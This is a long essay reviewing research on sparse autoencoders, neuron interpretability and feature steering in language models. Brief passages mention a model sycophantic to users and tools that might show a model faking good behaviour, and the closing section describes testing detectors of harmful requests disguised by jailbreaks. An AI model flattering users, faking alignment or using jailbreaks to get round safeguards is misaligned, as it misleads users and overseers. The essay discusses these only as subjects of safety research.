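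A year later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers. They argued that trying to explain AI through its small parts was probably a mistake. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behavior neuron by neuron. In their view, large neural networks are also complex systems, so researchers should start with patterns across the whole system.

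Hendrycks and Hiscott added an argument from compression. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott supported their view with interpretability's track record. Over more than a decade, researchers had announced a series of methods for looking inside neural networks, and each had disappointed. One example came from a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron that seemed to respond to one clear pattern responded to quite different sentences in another dataset. Casper had also accused Anthropic of ignoring this study. Hendrycks and Hiscott put SAEs at the end of this list and judged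 the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They did not want all such research to stop, but they thought its track record, rather than the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers, should decide how much attention it gets.

The compression argument is weaker against SAEs than it looks, because an SAE describes one token at a time and isn't expected to summarize a whole model. In Sonnet, it used fewer than 300 features per token on average. A huge model can still have short explanations for particular answers, as the Kobe Bryant example suggests. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because nobody knows what was in the variance that Anthropic's SAE failed to reconstruct, which was about a third of the total. Hendrycks also had a stake in the outcome, having helped develop representation engineering, the top-down approach that the essay recommends instead.

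Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answered the general argument that complex systems defy explanation. Potts argued that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts also listed cases where studying a network's internals had led to better models. On safety, Potts largely agreed with the critics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals warned of the problem or helped fix it. Potts had no safety success to cite and advised the field to diversify away from AI safety.

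### The case that a reasonable bet drew too much of the field

Hendrycks and Hiscott opened their essay with Google DeepMind's decision to give SAEs a lower priority. They described the decision accurately on the website, but in a newsletter edition they wrote that it applied to mechanistic interpretability. The team that made the decision was still doing interpretability, and its reasons were less sweeping than those in the essay.

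Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained those reasons in March 2025. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare a dictionary with, and the team wasn't sure that such a list exists. An imperfect tool could still be useful, for instance by helping to show that a model was faking good behavior. So the team looked for indirect evidence. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be valuable for hard problems later, SAEs should already make something new possible, or at least come close to the best existing method. The team tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, a task that mattered to other people, and SAEs did worse than linear probes.

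That result alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups' negative results also influenced them, as did the fact that few of the successes involved realistic tasks with a proper comparison. They wrote that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find compelling cases where SAEs do better than other methods.

Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs. They reasoned that a modest chance of transforming all of interpretability can justify putting a large part of a small field to work on a tool. If that chance shrinks, the tool deserves a smaller share of the field's effort, even if it is still useful and hasn't changed. They said SAEs were not useless and that some people should continue to work on them. They also acknowledged that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to distinguish from fixable ones.

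Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed in the comments, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers than a linear probe. In Marks's view, the failure therefore reflected the limits of interpretability on that task more than a problem with SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people cared about detecting harmful intent, and that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but the clear gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

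Marks then made the most significant concession from Anthropic's side, agreeing that the many people who had valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety" "probably do have a big update to make". Enumerative safety needs an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what goes on in a model, which is close to the complete list of concepts that had first attracted safety researchers. Marks had never shared that hope and had thought of SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations that was loosely tied to the model's workings. One of the DeepMind authors had described them in nearly the same terms.

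By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had become more critical of its own record. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it wrote that it had made significant tactical errors, mainly by measuring progress with reconstruction error and sparsity instead of useful tasks. The team had taken up SAEs hoping to read any activation, but in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether that was possible. It listed the success with leading models among "certain basic hurdles" that researchers had cleared, whereas Anthropic had treated the same result as the answer to the main open question.

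The essay also shows the team moving somewhat closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's view. The team had come to see a network as some legible structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and thought interpretability had made little progress on the tail. But it still called SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

One commenter objected to this position, arguing that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what use their theories would be. The DeepMind team had anticipated the objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagreed about how much undirected research the field should support, and they found it hard to tell whether too many people were trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their view that the field had over-invested was an informed impression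 and was not based on a count of researchers.

### Where the views part

Some of the conflict is only apparent. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are powerful for finding unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones, and it sorts the positive and negative results by this distinction. Marks and the DeepMind team could both accept much of this, but four disagreements remain.

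1. **Do larger dictionaries find real concepts?** Templeton's team thought that features reflect what the model represents, though it had no sure way to check. The DeepMind team doubted that a true set of concepts exists to be found, and Hendrycks and Hiscott suspected that models may not run on neat human concepts at all.
2. **Do features beat simpler methods?** Casper and the DeepMind team both made this the test of usefulness. Marks accepted the principle but thought that researchers had often picked tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping.
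3. **Did the 2024 results cause the growth in SAE research?** Casper worried about the influence of Anthropic's publicity, and Hendrycks and Hiscott about that of its leaders. But Templeton and colleagues describe a "flurry of work" that followed the 2023 papers, so the growth had begun before anyone had heard of Golden Gate Claude.
4. **Was the concentration on SAEs a mistake?** This depends partly on the other three answers, and partly on what researchers could have known when they chose. A bet can lose and still have been sensible, and it can also be sensible for one laboratory but not for most of a field.

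## Do larger dictionaries find the concepts the model uses?

Anthropic and OpenAI both found that loss fell predictably as they spent more compute on larger dictionaries, but a lower loss doesn't mean that the features match anything in the model. OpenAI's paper describes a limiting case in which an infinitely wide dictionary, with one active feature per token, reconstructs every activation perfectly without explaining anything. Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, but extra features can lower the loss in the same way, by recording finer distinctions.

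The model's prediction loss is also a poor guide to what a dictionary has missed. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper, basically agreed and proposed also judging SAEs on explainability, meaning whether people can describe exactly when each feature fires.

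Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can measure how many an SAE has found only on synthetic data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and others very rarely. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but OpenAI's TopK design recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

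The SAEs learned the common directions and missed the rare ones, much as the Sonnet dictionaries missed rare concepts. With the frequencies the team used, the most common 8% of directions account for more than half of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well without learning the rest.

The artificial data is more crowded than real activations. It has one active direction for every five dimensions, while a typical SAE that the same team trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B used one active feature for every 14 dimensions. The task was still possible in principle. When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other training methods recovered almost none. The training method can therefore matter a lot even when the loss seems acceptable.

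### Feature splitting and absorption

In the Sonnet dictionaries, one San Francisco feature became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew. Eleven directions can reconstruct the model's activations on San Francisco text more accurately than one. But all three dictionaries describe the same model, and the loss doesn't measure whether Sonnet itself uses one San Francisco concept, eleven, or some other number.

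One possible reply is that all the levels are real, just as a city and its neighborhoods are. Paulo and Belrose (2025) take a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describing feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activations into categories, which people can then divide further. They cite other researchers' finding that a second SAE, called a meta SAE, can break the features of the first into more specific ones. If that's right, a larger dictionary gives a more detailed description, but no size makes it complete.

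Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to defend. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the L feature may not fire because the lion feature has absorbed its role.

The sparsity penalty encourages the dictionary to merge concepts that occur together into one feature. Suppose "lion" puts two perpendicular directions of length 1 into the activation, one for the initial letter and one for the animal. If two features represent them separately, each with an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single lion feature can point along the sum of the two directions, which has a length of √2, and reconstruct the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. TopK has no such penalty, but merging the two features still frees one of the k places for another feature.

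Anyone who treats the L feature as a detector for words starting with L will therefore find that it fails to activate on some of them for no apparent reason. A deception feature could likewise fail to activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own feature. Larger dictionaries have more room for such specific features, and Paulo and Belrose note that absorption increases with dictionary size.

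### Dictionaries trained from different random seeds

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with 32,768 features each. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

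The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers used a standard algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with its own partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched encoder directions or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

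Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary fired on characters inside longer words, often in other languages, and their cosine similarity was 0.10. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but each run missed some interpretable features that another run found.

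Paulo and Belrose found that as they added seeds, the share of features unique to one dictionary was fitted significantly better by a curve that levels off above zero than by one that falls to zero. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that each dictionary is a sample from a longer list of real concepts, because enough seeds would then eventually find everything on the list and the share would fall towards zero. However, nine seeds are too few to be sure where the curve ends.

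Overlap also fell as the dictionaries grew, which suggests that scale alone will not make them converge. Longer training raised overlap, as did the older L1 penalty. Previous work with smaller L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. Anthropic used L1 for Sonnet, so its dictionaries may be more stable than these figures suggest, while OpenAI used the less stable TopK for GPT-4. Neither company reported in its 2024 paper how much two of its largest dictionaries would overlap.

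Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply so far in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For several models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE designs, they estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The features likely to reappear carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Removing an unstable feature, one unlikely to reappear, made little difference, and most unstable features responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

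The unstable features often formed groups that covered the same small subspace (the same few dimensions of the activation) in every run, so they weren't just noise. But each SAE divided that subspace into directions differently. The team reproduced this on synthetic data, where SAEs could recover the right subspace without recovering the individual features that had generated it.

This supports many uses of SAEs, such as studying the main influences on an answer. It gives less support to the hope of a complete list of the model's concepts. If the individual directions are arbitrary, their names are too, and a concept that matters for safety may be rare enough to fall in the unstable part. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that SAEs can function alike without learning reproducible features.

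### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

A feature can be easy to interpret because it reflects a pattern in the text, even if the model has learned nothing about that pattern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose weights they randomized in three ways. As a control, they also fed a trained model random input, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

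A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature had fired on those tokens. On the largest Pythia, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. On the smallest models, though, the trained version scored better, consistent with what Bricken's team had found for its one-layer transformer.

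A random model can give such results because text is already sparse: any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few word directions, x = Σ zⱼ wⱼ, with most of the zⱼ equal to zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix M, the result is

Mx = Σ zⱼ (M wⱼ)

The directions are new, but the same few zⱼ are active. An SAE can learn the new directions and get a clean feature for each word, even though the layer has learned nothing. Real layers are more complicated, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggested that a random network with nonlinear steps can also preserve sparse structure, and perhaps increase it.

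They say explicitly that their result does not mean SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models. They also measured how widely each feature's activation was distributed over different tokens, which distinguished trained models from random ones. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features were becoming more abstract. In random models it generally stayed low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens.

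SAE researchers responded similarly. In replies relayed in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but thought the automated scoring method partly explained them. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap's team suggests that chess differs from language because important chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the input.

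The best evidence for a feature comes from concepts that aren't visible in single words. Sonnet's code-error feature, for example, fires on many kinds of errors. An SAE trained on a random network would be very unlikely to produce such a feature, though Anthropic chose the example. Better scoring can also help. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a score based on human-labelled concepts in images dropped sharply when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, while a widely used monosemanticity score hardly changed.

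### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov's team went a step further by keeping the language model intact and randomizing part of the SAE. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction is random and never changes, while the encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** each feature's encoder pattern is random and never changes. Training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds for firing.
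- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts out random, and training may turn it only as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or higher.

The paper's summary reports that these baselines match ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit would, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

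These near-ties come from the soft-frozen decoder, because training can still move its features a long way towards useful directions. A direction made of 0.8 parts of its random start and 0.6 parts of any perpendicular target satisfies the soft-freezing rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the target. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

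The fully frozen versions do clearly worse than an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen decoder, 58% for the frozen decoder and 60% for the frozen encoder. For editing facts, the frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62 and an ordinary SAE 0.72–0.74. The frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, which determines the text that each feature fires on, so its features can have clear interpretations that come from training.

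The results for detecting concepts are more worrying, because at one sparsity setting an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. This also weakens OpenAI's probe test, which took the best of up to 16 million features for each task. Chance can't fully explain the results in OpenAI's test, though, because the GPT-4 scores kept improving during training while the number of features stayed the same.

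Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, since SAEs do beat random baselines in other tests. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared SAE features with an equal number of completely random directions in a system for predicting clinical trial outcomes, and the SAE features scored higher on every measure of interpretability. SAEs can still pass a benchmark because it is too easy, and there are several benchmarks to check. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that the popular suite SAEBench uses six proxies for quality, because nobody can directly measure how well features match what they are supposed to represent.

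### The argument that neurons are already readable

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the assumption behind all these tests that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study. If Cammarata is right, researchers can skip the SAE and its dependence on random seeds, because the neurons are parts of the model itself. Neurons have a natural set of axes, unlike the residual stream, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

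Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in 2023.

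Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example came from an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, and now says that no later part of the network uses the supposed hidden car signal. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

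According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to do unrelated things developed in small, sensible steps. One detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests some of these ideas on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what each neuron does in different contexts. Most had a single function, or one whose effects far outweighed the rest, though the team acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

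The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The second result is more impressive, because random text is usually so unlike the text that activates a neuron that even a vague description is enough to tell them apart.

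In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases.

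Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. Facts did involve many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a reader could still follow how the model recalled the fact. (Their second post tests neurons as detectors and steering vectors.)

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because those comparisons used the combined outputs of a layer's neurons instead of the neurons' own activations.

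### How much depends on the threshold

None of these figures measures the number of concepts per neuron directly, and each depends on a choice of threshold. Cammarata says the 90% varies with how far one looks into weak activations and what counts as one job. A Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When Cammarata considered only strong activations, in relatively small samples, about 97% of the poles were free of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata thinks a single score matters little and included one partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

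SAE features have the same problem. Weak activations of the Sonnet features often had little to do with the features' names, so a fair comparison has to treat weak activations the same way for neurons and features.

Goodfire's sparsity figure also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that under Goodfire's rule the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. If one ranks all the neurons together, keeping 12% is enough to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

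The same post applied that limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These numbers cover all the layers, whereas the Sonnet SAEs used fewer than 300 features at one layer, with up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Even so, a person could not read 286,000 neurons for every token. The post does not test whether each neuron has a single function, but its writers plan to test this in a labelling study.

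Another argument for SAEs draws on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which stresses that superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, not the same thing as having them. A model could therefore have mostly readable neurons and still represent further concepts as combinations of them, which someone reading the neurons one at a time would miss.

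Anthropic's comparison of randomly chosen features and neurons in Sonnet also favored the features. Cammarata would presumably reply that the tools of 2024 underrated neurons. That's plausible, but better tools might also describe features better, and the new neuron studies don't show whether features or neurons would improve more.

### What result would settle the question

The most convincing test would use a large model that researchers have shown relies on certain concepts, perhaps because they trained it to. They would train dictionaries of increasing size on this model, with several seeds at each size. A known concept would count as found if a matching feature appeared in every run and fired whenever the concept was present. Switching the feature off from its normal strength would also have to remove the behavior that depends on the concept.

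It would be reasonable to say that larger dictionaries find the concepts the model uses if the share of concepts found rose towards 100% as dictionaries grew, and stayed far above the share for dictionaries with frozen parts. If the share levelled off while the overlap between seeds kept falling, the extra features would divide the same activations more finely.

Researchers could also use the same model to compare features with neurons. They would describe both with the same tool, allow both the same increase in loss, and test the descriptions on text that nearly matches them, such as passages about other shipwrecks for the Titanic neuron. If they found as many of the known concepts using neurons, with no more units to read per token, they would have little reason to train an SAE on that model just to list its concepts.

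## Do features beat simpler methods?

Even if its features only roughly match what a model represents, an SAE could be worth training if it did some job better than simpler tools. In an appendix to the Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues compare features with steering vectors in seven cases where a feature had successfully steered Sonnet. For each case, they built an ordinary steering vector from one or two examples and adjusted its strength by hand.

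In two cases (agreement and awareness of gender bias), the vectors steered Sonnet about as well as the features did. In the other five (secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine), the researchers found no strength at which the vector was useful. They also could not interpret any of the vectors from the text that most strongly activated each one.

The comparison favored the features in two ways. Templeton's team had picked cases where features worked, so it did not test them where they might fail, and it built the vectors from very little data. If each example's activation contains the concept's direction plus unrelated variation from its topic, length and tone, averaging n examples on each side keeps the concept's direction and divides the typical size of the unrelated part by √n. With 72 examples on each side, the unrelated part is about 8.5 times smaller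 than with one. The team acknowledged that most applications would allow more examples, and that simpler methods might then work as well as features or better.

### Steering Claude away from social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) evaluated steering with standard tests rather than single prompts. The researchers chose 29 features from Sonnet's largest dictionary, most of them related to social bias or politics. They steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 while Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, medicine, social bias and political opinions.

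Sonnet's knowledge scores held up reasonably well when any of the 29 features was set between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range. The May paper set the bridge feature to 10. If the scale is the same, Golden Gate Claude's most famous reply came from a setting that would have made Sonnet noticeably worse at other work. The gender-bias feature shows this kind of decline. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, Sonnet normally offered both "he" and "she". With the feature at 5, it used "she" and remarked that nursing is historically a female profession. At 12, it talked about elementary school teachers instead.

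Within the usable range, steering with features changed the model's answers, but not always the expected ones. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't particularly fire on text about age. A feature for anti-abortion views changed Sonnet's answers on immigration by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a feature about immigrants taking jobs. Anthropic's researchers concluded that you can't reliably predict what steering with a feature will do from its name.

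Whether this is worse than simply telling Sonnet which views to hold depends on how precise that method is. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) reports what happened when researchers tried it.

| Change made to Sonnet | Rise in anti-abortion answers | Rise in anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | 50 points | 22 points |
| Prompt, from "generally" for abortion rights to "generally" against | 70 points | 35 points |

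The prompts had a larger effect on the intended subject and a roughly proportional side effect. Both methods affected both subjects, so the link between the subjects probably comes from Sonnet, which was trained on a lot of text by people who hold both views, rather than from a flaw in the SAE. Prompts were also unpredictable. Telling Sonnet that it was "strongly" against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than telling it that it was "generally" against abortion (83%).

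The most encouraging result came from features for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives, which lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without making Sonnet less accurate on the bias test, but it lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%. The comparison with prompts covered only abortion and immigration, so it doesn't show whether asking Sonnet to be balanced would have worked as well.

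### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, *AxBench*, on two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used Google's published SAEs for these models and drew 500 concepts from the automatically generated descriptions of the SAEs' features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that contained it, and the researchers added 72 that did not. The test set included deliberately misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

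They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For steering, a language model gave each reply three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the final score 0.

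| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
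| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

With enough examples, the difference of averages beat the SAE at both tasks, as Templeton's team had suspected it might. But both steered poorly, and only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, came close to fine-tuning. On the larger model, prompting worked far better than every other method.

The linear probe did very well at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, while an unrelated topic adds some varying multiple of (1, 1). The best probe has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the topic and leaves only the concept. Steering along that direction also lowers the second number, which the concept itself never does. A good detector can therefore be a bad steering vector, so whether SAE features beat simpler methods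 depends on the method and the task.

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature. Much of its deficit therefore came from the feature descriptions. These tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas, which Wu and colleagues say partly explains the SAE's results. However, the features picked with labelled examples steered the model no better than the original ones, and counting words detected the concepts almost as accurately. The same examples could also be used to train a probe, which scored higher still on detection.

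AxBench also weakens the argument that an SAE saves money because it finds millions of directions at once. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so 144 examples for one concept cost under a cent, and enough for 16,000 concepts would cost under $140. They then built dictionaries of that size from labelled data. But they took the list of concepts from an SAE, so these figures leave out the cost of deciding what to label.

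### Choosing better features for steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, instead of relying on automatic descriptions. The tags came from 11 forums and included "baseball" in the sports forum. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired. They discarded rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

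On several forums, the features now steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as a prompt. Skipping the check for whether a feature influenced the output made little difference. Features that tracked a subject well usually also caused the model to write about it, which is stronger evidence that their names are accurate than the bias study had found.

The tie with LoRA is less certain because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running it on the new tags. Prompting scored higher on those tags than on AxBench's concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have too. They also kept only the 50 best matches, so they tested concepts already known to have a good feature. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good feature for it in the dictionary. The result still shows that AxBench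 underestimated what the best features can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for a product.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A detector that needs fewer examples, or tolerates worse ones, would be valuable even if other methods beat it under ideal conditions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, thought that SAEs might have this advantage. A probe on raw activations can learn accidental patterns from thousands of numbers, and this should happen less often if the probe uses only a few features, each close to a human concept.

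They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard methods, from logistic regression (the usual linear probe) to small neural networks, applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

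With so many combinations, some SAE probe was bound to win on some dataset by luck. So the researchers simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on one set of held-out data, and then tests it on another. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes.

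On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of the harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and, in a separate comparison with logistic regression, gave up to half of the examples the wrong label. SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. Evidently, features in other dictionaries do not always respond to one concept in several languages, as some Sonnet features did.

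In October 2024, Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers on prompts about the misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. Anthropic's classifier used the highest value that each feature reached anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the relevant words could be anywhere. The baseline did the same with each raw coordinate of the residual stream, but a single coordinate has no particular meaning, so its maximum carries little information.

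Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baseline probes 2.2% of the time. Using each feature's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline probes could also combine tokens by learning which ones to attend to. The researchers didn't have Anthropic's dataset, so the original advantage may have been real on that one task. Their forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, says that although they wanted SAEs to win, they repeatedly saw promising improvements disappear after they worked harder on the baseline.

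Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones produced slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues, whose negative results contributed to Google DeepMind's change of direction, tested a detector that a company might deploy. It had to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, even those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's safeguards. The researchers trained it on about 4,000 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included prompts that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous instruction.

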